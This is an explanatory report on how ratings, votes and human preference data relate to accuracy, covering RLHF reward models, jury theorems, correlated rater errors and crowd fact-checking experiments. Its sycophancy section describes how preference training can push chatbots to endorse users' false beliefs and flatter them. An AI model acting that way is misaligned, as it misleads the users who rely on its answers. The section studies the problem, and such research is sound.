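# Does crowd approval track truth? Votes, ratings and the training of AI on human preferences

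## What approval measures and how it is used to train AI

Websites, shops and AI companies collect ratings from very large numbers of people. A reader upvotes a post, a customer gives a kettle four stars, a chatbot user presses the thumbs-up button or picks the better of two answers. This report calls any favourable rating "approval". Companies combine the ratings using a rule of aggregation, such as a mean, a majority or a statistical model, and the result determines which post appears at the top of the page and which kettle comes first in a search. Developers also train AI models on records of which answers people preferred, and this shapes how chatbots answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) traces this kind of training to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system towards a goal.

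Accuracy is whether a claim or an answer is correct. It has to be measured independently of approval, since counting more upvotes cannot show that upvotes track truth. Approval and accuracy often go together. If the most popular bread recipe on a cookery site gave the wrong oven temperature, users would report the error within a day. But the two can differ even when nobody rates carelessly or in bad faith. A rumour that embarrasses one political party may collect thousands of likes from supporters of the other, who enjoyed it and didn't consider whether it was true.

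### Three questions behind one rating

A person who rates an answer may be judging whether it is true, whether it is useful, or whether they like it. Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether antibiotics would help. One answer is that antibiotics do not act on viruses and the cold will probably pass within a week or so. Another is sympathetic, supports trying antibiotics and includes a draft message to the doctor. A rater who cares about truth picks the first. A rater who cares about usefulness may well pick the second because it gives them something to do, and a rater who goes by liking may pick it because it is kind. The company records which answer each rater chose but not the reason.

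Instructions to raters narrow down what a rating measures but don't settle it. When OpenAI hired people to compare answers for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it gave them pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on the textbook. Raters had to combine these criteria into one ranking, so they still had to decide what to do when the more helpful answer was the less truthful one. The single score that developers compute from such rankings therefore mixes honesty with tone, format and length, and with the rater's culture and the layout of the screen.

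Approval mixes truth, usefulness and liking, which does no harm in tasks where liking is a reasonable thing to measure. Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and gives the choice between two poems as an example. Even when there is a right answer, the three tend to go together if the rater can check it, as when someone asks for a train's platform and soon learns whether the answer was correct. The mixture causes problems when the rater can't tell which answer is right. A person with no medical training and a minute to compare two accounts of a drug interaction has to go by how clear and confident each one sounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make these judgments under time pressure and in a particular cultural setting, and may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

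### Ground truth, correlation and AUC

To measure how well approval tracks accuracy, researchers need a ground truth, which is an independent standard of correctness to compare ratings with. Without one, they can measure only how much raters agree with each other, and people agree on many things that are false. Questions about arithmetic or capital cities have known answers, and a forecast can be checked once its date arrives. Most claims in the news have no answer key, so researchers usually use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers or other experts, who have the time, training and access to sources that a casual rater lacks.

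Studies then report how closely the ratings follow the standard, most often as a correlation between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that accuracy rises perfectly in line with ratings, 0 means that the two have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that better-liked items tend to be less accurate. Moderate correlations are easy to overestimate. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that the higher-rated of two random items is also the more accurate one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.5 raises that to 67%, and 0.8 to about 80%.

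Where the ground truth is either true or false, many studies instead use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three true claims have mean ratings of 4.5, 3.8 and 3.0, and three false claims have 4.0, 2.5 and 2.0. The true claim has the higher rating in seven of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

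The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a full star to every claim would leave it unchanged. Sorting claims into true and false requires a cut-off as well as an order, and a good cut-off depends on how common false claims are. An AUC of 0.78 therefore does not mean that a website could sort 78% of claims correctly. If one post in a hundred is false, a system with an AUC of 0.9 that catches most of the false posts will typically flag several true posts for each false one.

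An imperfect ground truth also distorts these figures. Fact-checkers sometimes disagree among themselves, so their verdicts cannot all match the truth. If a crowd's ratings correlate 0.6 with the truth, experts' verdicts correlate 0.8 with it, and their errors are independent, the correlation between the crowd and the experts will be 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which makes the crowd look worse than it is. Shared errors have the opposite effect. If both groups trusted the same faulty report, their agreement would be counted as accuracy that the crowd does not have.

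### From comparisons to a trained model

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge, and then on example conversations, which teach it to answer in the right form. Preference training usually comes next. Its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

The first step is to collect preference data. Lambert describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a paid worker talked with a model, received two possible answers and marked a preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other, with no option for a tie. Other products ask for a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep the scores as supplementary information.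 Even the eight-point ratings were reduced to a record of which answer the worker preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Collecting the data is still expensive, and a fairly small contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000.

The winning answer in such a record need not be correct. It was only preferred to one other answer, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. If two answers to a history question are false, one is still recorded as the winner, and the pair goes into the training data in the same form as any other.

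In the second step, developers fit a reward model: a second AI model, usually a language model adapted to give out a single number, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The usual link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

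P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula also works in reverse, from choices to rewards. If raters prefer A 62% of the time, A's reward is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38, which is about 0.49.

Developers rarely collect a hundred votes on one pair. They adjust the reward model over many thousands of different pairs until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and rely on it to learn what the preferred responses have in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences.

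The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a question changes no prediction. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning alone, and a bad answer can have a high reward if the alternatives were worse. The formula also doesn't account for why raters chose an answer. If 62% of them preferred A to B, the gap is 0.5 whether they noticed a mistake in B or found A friendlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device, and adds that the comparisons poorly determine its scores for answers unlike any that people compared.

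The third step trains the chatbot itself. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Left to run freely, this could carry the chatbot far from anything that people had rated, into the region where the scores are least dependable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

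average reward − (1/β) × KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from where they began. The setting β controls the optimisation pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes towards high-scoring answers. A small β makes drift costly and keeps the chatbot close to its old behaviour, while a large β lets it chase reward. Developers can also apply pressure with no further training at all, by drawing N answers to the same prompt and showing the user only the one with the highest score. There, a larger N means more pressure.

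Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which takes less computing because it adjusts the chatbot on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Both methods push the chatbot towards answers resembling those that people chose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. If none of the chatbot's attempts at a question is correct, the reward model can only favour one wrong answer over another.

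### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. A chatbot that confirms a user's mistaken sum is being sycophantic. The user's belief can also be implied. Shapira and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. A chatbot that responds by explaining the experts' motives has accepted the premise that they lie.

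Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy using only prompts that convey a false belief, and take the average degree to which a model's answers endorse it. Agreeing with a user who is right therefore doesn't count as sycophancy. They also exclude mistakes that a model would make even if the user had given no hint of an opinion, since those come from a lack of competence. Other researchers use the word more broadly, to include excessive praise, emotional validation or a general reluctance to push back, even where no fact is at stake. Those broader uses are harder to test because they require a judgment about how much praise a poem or a business plan deserved.

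Sycophancy can lead raters to prefer a false answer, and the rater may be the person whose belief is wrong. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the people who write the prompts should also judge the answers. Giving the two jobs to different people might reduce the bias, but it makes long conversations hard to collect, because someone has to choose an answer before the next message can be written.

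### The place of human preference data in 2026

Human preferences are now one training signal among several. For mathematics, programming and similar work, developers can often use verifiable rewards, which are based on a correctness check such as a unit test. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, and because noise from a reward model might have overwhelmed the training signal. *What Broke & Why* reports that teams training models for reasoning or agent work often skip preference tuning entirely. According to that guide, preference tuning is good for shaping a model's taste but does little for its correctness.

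A program cannot check advice, explanation, legal drafting or tone. For such work, *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to assess quality in expert fields, identifies preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant kinds of feedback. Training on preferences does not always require new human judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, collected no new human labels for its RLHF stage. It took prompts from an existing collection of human comparisons, ignored which answers had won, and used a publicly available reward model for all the scoring. Reusing a reward model saves money, but it also carries over any bias the model has toward long or flattering answers.

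Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. Academic studies have found that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, according to the book's chapter on synthetic data, yet leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with a full release of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a commercial chatbot's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received.

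## When adding more raters brings a crowd closer to the truth

One person's rating is unreliable, and the usual remedy is to collect more ratings. The mathematical argument for this dates from 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved his jury theorem about votes between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of choosing the correct option, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are independent, meaning that knowing whether one voter was right doesn't help predict whether another was. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is correct rises toward certainty as the group grows.

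Suppose each rater is independently right 60% of the time. With three raters, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. Eleven raters raise this to 75%, and 101 raters to 98%.

The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. The wrong side may come up more often in a few tosses, but over many tosses the share of correct votes settles near 60%, which is a majority. Even raters who are right only 51% of the time can produce a majority that is right 95% of the time, though it takes about 6,800 of them. If raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. When each rater is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right only about 16% of the time, so it would be better to ask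 one person. Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a rate of 45% means that something is pulling people towards the wrong answer.

Adding raters can also make a crowd less accurate if the new raters are less skilled. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 90% of the time. Because the two can outvote the expert, the majority is right only 79% of the time. It would take about 40 of the weaker raters, voting without the expert, to match the expert alone. An organiser who knew each person's accuracy p could weight the votes by the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The expert's vote would then count for 2.2 and the other two for 0.4 each, so the expert would win every disagreement. But someone running a website that counts thumbs-up rarely knows anyone's accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) identifies unequal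 skill as the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. This is less of a problem if the organiser draws each group at random from the same population, because a larger group is then no less skilled on average.

### Averaging guesses about an ox

Star ratings are usually averaged rather than counted as a majority vote. The classic case of averaging is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and analysed 787 of them, after excluding 13 that were defective or illegible. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight, and thought this creditable to "the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment".

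Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found small errors in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, not 1,198, and the median guess was 1,208 pounds, not 1,207. The mean guess was exactly right at 1,197 pounds, though only one of the 787 competitors had guessed that weight.

The mean and the median differ because the low guesses were further from the middle than the high ones, so how the guesses were combined mattered even here. If the organisers had asked people to vote on whether the ox would weigh more than 1,200 pounds, and people had voted in line with their guesses, the majority would have wrongly said yes.

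Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If people guess independently and have no shared tendency to go high or low, the typical error of the mean is the standard deviation of the guesses divided by the square root of their number. The Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and 62/√787 is 2.2, so a miss of a couple of pounds would have been normal, and the mean matched the exact weight partly by luck.

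The crowd was also well suited to the task. The entry fee discouraged jokers, and the prize gave people a reason to be accurate. Galton compared the average competitor to the average voter, but Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged the meat on live cattle as part of their job. If he was right, the ox contest shows that a crowd of knowledgeable people can be accurate when their estimates are pooled, which is less surprising than accuracy from a random crowd.

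### Correlated errors

Voters can fail to be independent in Condorcet's sense even when they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never meet still tend to be right or wrong together if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about a question. On a voting site, visitors who see the current score before they vote may also follow it, which makes their votes more correlated.

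Let c be the average correlation between two raters' errors. If individual ratings have variance v, the mean of n independent ratings has variance v/n. With correlation, the variance is v × [1 + (n − 1)c]/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses this to work out how many independent raters would give an equally steady average:

effective crowd size = n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

When the correlation between raters' errors, c, is 0.1, 100 raters count as about nine independent ones, and 1,000 count as just under ten. The effective number can never exceed 1/c, here ten. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had earlier derived limits of this kind for estimates with correlated errors. A correlation of 0.1 among the Plymouth guesses would have raised the crowd's typical miss from about 2 pounds to about 20.

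A correlation of this size is easy to overlook. For raters who are right 60% of the time, c = 0.1 means only that when one is right, the chance that another is right rises from 60% to 64%. The judgments of pooled AI models can be much more correlated than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges is worth about two independent votes.

Effective size measures how steady an average is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* points out that it does not determine how often a majority is right, because that depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose 101 people are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.125, which gives the crowd an effective size of between seven and eight. If the correlation arises because everybody copies the same person on one question in eight and thinks independently on the rest, the majority is right about 93% of the time.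 It does no better than a single rater on the copied questions, but it gets 98% of the others right.

In the other crowd nobody copies, but a quarter of the questions are misleading. Because of a common misconception, only 30% of people answer those correctly, compared with 70% on the other questions. The majority gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, for a total of 75%, and even a million raters would do no better. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a crowd grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared influences make each rater more likely to be wrong than right.

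Condorcet's assumptions therefore conflict. To treat raters as independent, we have to hold fixed everything they share, including any misleading evidence. But when the evidence is misleading, they are no longer more often right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic theorem, which requires only that circumstances that help raters are at least as common as circumstances that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups still do better under that assumption, but their accuracy levels off below 100%.

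### Shared bias

People can also err in the same direction without influencing each other. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes the guesses of an audience of about 5,000. Their average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 metres, fairly close to the true 324, but their average for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when there were 134. Stafford suspects that people relied on the famous emperors they could remember. Adding another 5,000 people who did the same would not have brought the average closer to 134.

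When people rate answers, the shared bias may be a liking for answers that agree with them. A simple model shows what this does to a crowd. Suppose that

rating = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.6 × agreement + noise,

where accuracy is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and agreement is 1 for an answer that fits the raters' existing beliefs and 0 for one that doesn't. The noise differs from rater to rater, with a standard deviation of 2. These weights are invented for illustration. They describe people who care about truth, but care somewhat more about agreement.

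A true but unwelcome answer gets an average rating of 0.4, and a false but agreeable one gets 0.6. With one rating for each answer, noise almost hides this gap, and the false answer gets the higher rating about 53% of the time. Averaging over n independent raters divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so the false answer wins 76% of the time with 100 raters and about 99% of the time with 1,000. The extra ratings measure what people like more precisely, and because people here prefer the false answer, a larger crowd is more reliably wrong.

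The damage would be easy to miss in a summary figure. Suppose half of all answers are true, half are agreeable, and the two properties are unrelated. Pairing a true answer with a false one then gives four equally common combinations. With enough raters, the true answer wins in every combination except the one where only the false answer is agreeable. The AUC therefore rises from 0.56 with one rater to 0.75 with 1,000, and a researcher who looked only at the AUC would conclude that adding raters had helped. It did help when the two answers were equally agreeable, because a crowd of 1,000 almost always picks the true one in those pairs.

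### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes only a minority of the crowd knows the right answer, so a majority vote gets it wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule for recovering the right answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

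The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to the trade publication RetailWire, about a third of a group of MIT students correctly said no, while the group expected only 23% to do so. The rule selects "no" because it was more popular than predicted. People who know about Harrisburg tend to realise that many others don't, while people who believe the capital is Philadelphia expect almost everyone to agree with them.

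Prelec and colleagues explain the logic by imagining two worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital, and 60% of people say yes. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% say yes. A majority vote cannot distinguish the two worlds because yes wins in both. People know both percentages but not which world they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, lower than predicted, which shows that they are in the world where Philadelphia is not the capital.

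Prelec and colleagues show why weighting votes by confidence can fail. They construct two questions with the same votes and confidence. In both, two-thirds of people vote yes, the yes voters are 67% sure and the no voters are 83% sure. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no rule based on votes and confidence alone can get both right. People's predictions of the vote do distinguish the questions, because they expect a yes vote of between 71% and 86% on the first and between 25% and 50% on the second. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* also reports experimental evidence against relying on confidence. People are more confident in popular answers, so greater confidence goes with being right when the majority is right, but with being wrong when the majority is wrong.

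Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general-knowledge questions, where the rule had little information to use because people mostly predicted that votes would split roughly evenly.

They also asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the market prices of twentieth-century artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional could reasonably assume that expensive works are rare, but the vote counted that shared assumption once per person, so the panel did worse than its average member. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" once about 25% of the panel chose it.

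The rule cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has. If everyone's evidence is misleading, it will select the answer that fits that evidence. It also adds little if people cannot predict each other's answers and guess 50%. Someone who wants an answer to win can enter a dishonestly low prediction for it, and Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest responses. The theory also assumes that people are trying to say what is true, but people rating posts or chatbot answers may say what they like instead. The rule will then find the answer that more people like than expected, which may still be false.

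### Whether agreement is evidence of competence

Condorcet assumed that voters were competent and worked out how often their majority would be right. Someone looking at a page of ratings can usually see that people agree but not whether any of them are competent. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) argue in *How wise is the crowd* that agreement can itself be evidence of competence if the judgments are independent and free of systematic bias.

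With numerical estimates, agreement suggests skill because skilled people's answers scatter less around the truth. If three strangers independently measure a field and their results differ by only a metre, they probably know how to measure fields. With a choice between options, agreement suggests skill because guessers seldom all pick the same one. Suppose a group of three is equally likely to consist of guessers or of experts who are right 90% of the time, and that there are three options. Guessers will all agree about 11% of the time, and experts about 73% of the time. Seeing all three agree therefore raises the probability that they are experts from 50% to 87%. With ten options it rises to 99%, because guessers would all agree only 1% of the time.

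In simulations where skill varied from person to person, Pfänder and colleagues found that closer agreement was very strongly associated with more accurate answers in groups of every size they tried. Agreement was also associated with greater competence, but the strength of that association ranged from very weak to very strong depending on how skill was distributed. An incompetent person can be right by luck, so a correct answer is only partial evidence of skill.

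The same researchers then ran six experiments with 1,197 participants in the UK and found that people do reason this way, but are not good at noticing when agreement is weaker evidence. In one experiment, participants saw experts' predictions of a stock price and rated the predictions' accuracy on a seven-point scale. When the experts were independent, close agreement raised the rating by 1.88 points. When all the experts owned the stock and would profit if others believed their figure, agreement should have counted for little, but it still raised the rating by 0.89 points. In another experiment, participants were slightly more confident in matching estimates when the people giving them had discussed the question first than when they had answered alone. That may be sensible, since discussion often improves a group's answers, but discussion can also let one person sway everyone else.

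It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether raters are independent and unbiased, because people who share a bias can agree as closely as experts do. Pfänder and colleagues give the example of Christian theologians who once broadly agreed that the Earth was about six thousand years old. They had done their own calculations, but they had all started from the same scripture.

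## Experiments that ask crowds whether a claim is true

Researchers test how accurately ordinary people judge the news by paying them to assess articles and comparing their pooled answers with the verdicts of professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts, cites that experiment as part of the theoretical basis for letting crowds check facts.

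Facebook supplied links to 796 articles. Its software had favoured articles that were spreading widely, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be misleading. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening lines, and drew 207 at random from the rest. They then recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, and half also saw the publisher's web domain. They rated each article on seven scales related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. Three freelance fact-checkers researched all 207 articles online and rated them too.

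### Disagreement among fact-checkers

The fact-checkers' scores had an average correlation of only 0.62 with each other. When they had to label an article true, misleading, false or "can't tell", all three chose the same label for about half the articles and three different labels for nearly 9%. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness, since the researchers had the three discuss a trial batch of 20 articles and found that they had reasoned grounds for disagreeing. Four experienced journalists who separately rated the same articles agreed about as well, with an average correlation of 0.67. The fact-checkers agreed less on political articles, with a correlation of 0.56, than on the others, with 0.69.

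Allen and colleagues used the 0.62 correlation as the benchmark for the crowd. They drew politically balanced groups of different sizes from the lay ratings and compared each group's average with the fact-checkers' average. The correlation was 0.58 for groups of eight who saw the source and 0.57 for groups of 12 who didn't. Neither figure was significantly below 0.62. For groups of 22 who saw the source, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

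This comparison favours the crowd, however. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the crowd's score is its correlation with the average of all three, which is steadier and so easier to predict. If the three fact-checkers' scores are equally spread out, a fourth fact-checker of the same standard would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average, slightly higher than the crowd of 22 had. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out the mismatch in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, and add that, according to data in the appendix to Allen and colleagues' paper, a crowd of 50 did slightly worse than a single fact-checker at predicting another fact-checker's ratings. That is still a good result for people who had read only a headline and a few lines.

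Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could separate true articles from the rest, taking the fact-checkers' most common label as the ground truth. With 26 raters, the AUC was 0.86 when they saw the source and 0.83 when they did not. Larger crowds hardly improved on this. The AUC was at least 0.90 for the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, but between 0.74 and 0.78 for the other 105. Some of the crowd's apparent errors were therefore on articles about which the fact-checkers themselves disagreed.

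Individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. The researchers could not audit how Facebook had chosen the articles, and acknowledged that it might have supplied easy ones. But when they repeated the analysis on headlines that other researchers had chosen for an earlier study, the crowd did substantially better, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than those.

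### Why crowds did worse on fresh news

In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) tested crowds on newly published news articles and found that the crowds performed worse than professionals. Each day for 39 days, the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality websites: one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. About 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication, producing 12,883 lay judgments of 135 articles.

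*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two of the researchers, reports that a crowd's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' most common answer less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the rest of the panel 72.8% of the time. Crowds of only people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning methods for combining the answers mostly added little, but the best two reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a single fact-checker scored on the articles used in that test.

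The choice of articles explains part of the difference from Allen and colleagues' results. Facebook's selection included articles from mainstream outlets, and Sanderson and Tucker mention preliminary research in which ordinary people judged mainstream news much better than news from low-quality sites. But professionals also find articles from low-quality sites hard to judge. Resnick and colleagues had four journalists rate articles from both earlier experiments. A first draft of their paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (2021), reports that the journalists' average correlation with each other was 0.47 on articles from fringe websites, compared with 0.65 overall. Panels of 19 or more lay raters predicted a journalist's ratings of these articles better than three other journalists did. The difficulty of the articles alone therefore doesn't explain why Godel's crowds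 did worse than professionals.

Timing may matter more. Godel and colleagues collected judgments before most fact-checks or follow-up reports could appear, while many of the articles that Allen and colleagues used were months or years old. Resnick and colleagues' raters also saw the articles weeks to months after publication, when there was more to find about them. This fits the idea that crowds depend on corrections others have already published. But none of the three experiments varied only the timing, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

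The gap may also be partly due to chance. Godel and colleagues scored each verdict as a match or a mismatch, which gives only 135 results. Resnick and colleagues calculate that if crowds and fact-checkers were both truly right 65% of the time, either score could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low. They compare a score of 62% for crowds of 25 with 69% for a fact-checker, a difference that chance could produce.

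Finally, taking the most common answer discards information. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) give an example in which ten raters use a scale from "pants on fire" (the most blatant lies) to "true". If six raters choose "false" and four choose "pants on fire", the most common answer is "false". It is still "false" if the other four choose "true" instead, though the second statement looks far more credible. When the researchers compared ways of combining real ratings of politicians' statements, the mean agreed with experts better than the median did, and the most common answer tended to make statements look truer than they were. Allen and colleagues averaged fine-grained scores, so their scoring method gave their crowds an advantage.

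### Searching for evidence before rating

Resnick and colleagues tested whether people judge articles better when they have to look for evidence first. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three procedures. The first group opened each article and rated how misleading it was on a seven-point scale. The second group had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found before rating the article. The third group did not search but looked at up to four links from the second group, chosen to include the favourites of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Under each procedure, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each of 368 articles.

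Liberals and conservatives agreed more when they had evidence. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.82 without research, 0.88 when people searched for themselves and 0.90 when they reviewed other people's links. The change was greater for the political articles in Facebook's set, where the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.81 with searching. The correlation hardly changed for the articles from Godel's experiment.

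To compare crowds with professionals fairly, the researchers left out one journalist at a time and tested how well panels of lay raters and panels of the other journalists predicted that journalist's ratings. The table gives the number of lay raters needed to predict the ratings as well as one, two or three of the other journalists.

| Procedure | One journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
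|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article only | 8 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Search for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Review others' links | 4 | 14 | more than 54 |

Panels of 16 people who had each done a search narrowly matched three journalists. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the set of articles at random, panels of 18 searchers beat three journalists in 66% of the draws, and the full panel of 54 did so in 97%. On political articles alone, even 54 lay raters did not match three journalists.

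People who reviewed the same links agreed with each other more than the searchers did, but larger panels of them were less accurate. The researchers suggest that the shared links led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

Searching may not explain all of the improvement. About 28% of the workers assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read, so the searchers who remained may have been more diligent.

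Other experiments found that searching online can make people more likely to believe false stories. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* describes one in which 3,006 people rated recently published stories. Those whom the researchers encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, and repeat experiments gave consistent results. The underlying paper, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues' *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (2023), found that the effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality information. It also found that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sites, so searching did not simply make people worse at telling true from false.

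The two sets of results are compatible if searching helps only when good evidence is available. Raters who look up a month-old rumour may find a correction, but if the rumour started this morning they may find only other sites repeating it. Resnick and colleagues also warn that if platforms came to rely on such searches, people spreading false stories could plant supporting pages for the raters to find.

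### Weighting raters by accuracy and calibration

Averaging gives well-informed and careless raters equal weight. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) measured how much accounting for differences between raters improves a crowd's judgments. They asked 376 people to judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to click on a scale from 0 to 1 to indicate the probability that it was true.

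A single participant picked at random was right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of ten or more people was right about 70% of the time. Averaging people's probabilities was more accurate, at 73% for ten people and 75% for 100, because it used their confidence as well as which side they were on. Converting each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before averaging gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, and it raised accuracy to about 77%.

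Suppose one person gives a claim a 95% chance of being true and two others give it 40%. A majority vote would label the claim false. Averaging the probabilities gives 58%, and averaging the log-odds gives 67%, so both methods rate the claim as probably true. Whether averaging improves on the vote depends on how reliable the confident person is. People are well calibrated if, for example, claims they give an 80% chance are true 80% of the time, and the participants were overconfident on average. If the person who said 95% is right only 60% of the time when giving that estimate, the researchers can replace the 95% with 60%. Both averages then drop to 47%, which changes the verdict to false.

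Correcting each person's ratings in this way raised accuracy to about 82% when there were at least 50 ratings per claim. Applying the same correction to everybody did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from knowing who was accurate and who was overconfident. The researchers learned this from each person's answers to 600 other claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false.

A website seldom has such an answer key, but Stinson and colleagues reached about 83% without one. Their program starts with provisional estimates of which claims are true and uses them to work out how each person tends to rate true and false claims. It then revises the estimates, giving more weight to people who seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. This works when errors are scattered. If most people shared a misconception across many claims, such a method could give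 more weight to the people who held it.

The method also needs many ratings from each person, but most website visitors leave only a few. For crowds in which each person rates only once, the researchers trained a model on the average, spread, lopsidedness and other features of the ratings. With 100 training claims already known to be true or false and 75 ratings per new claim, it also reached about 83%. All these figures come from general-knowledge claims, on which people have little reason to take sides.

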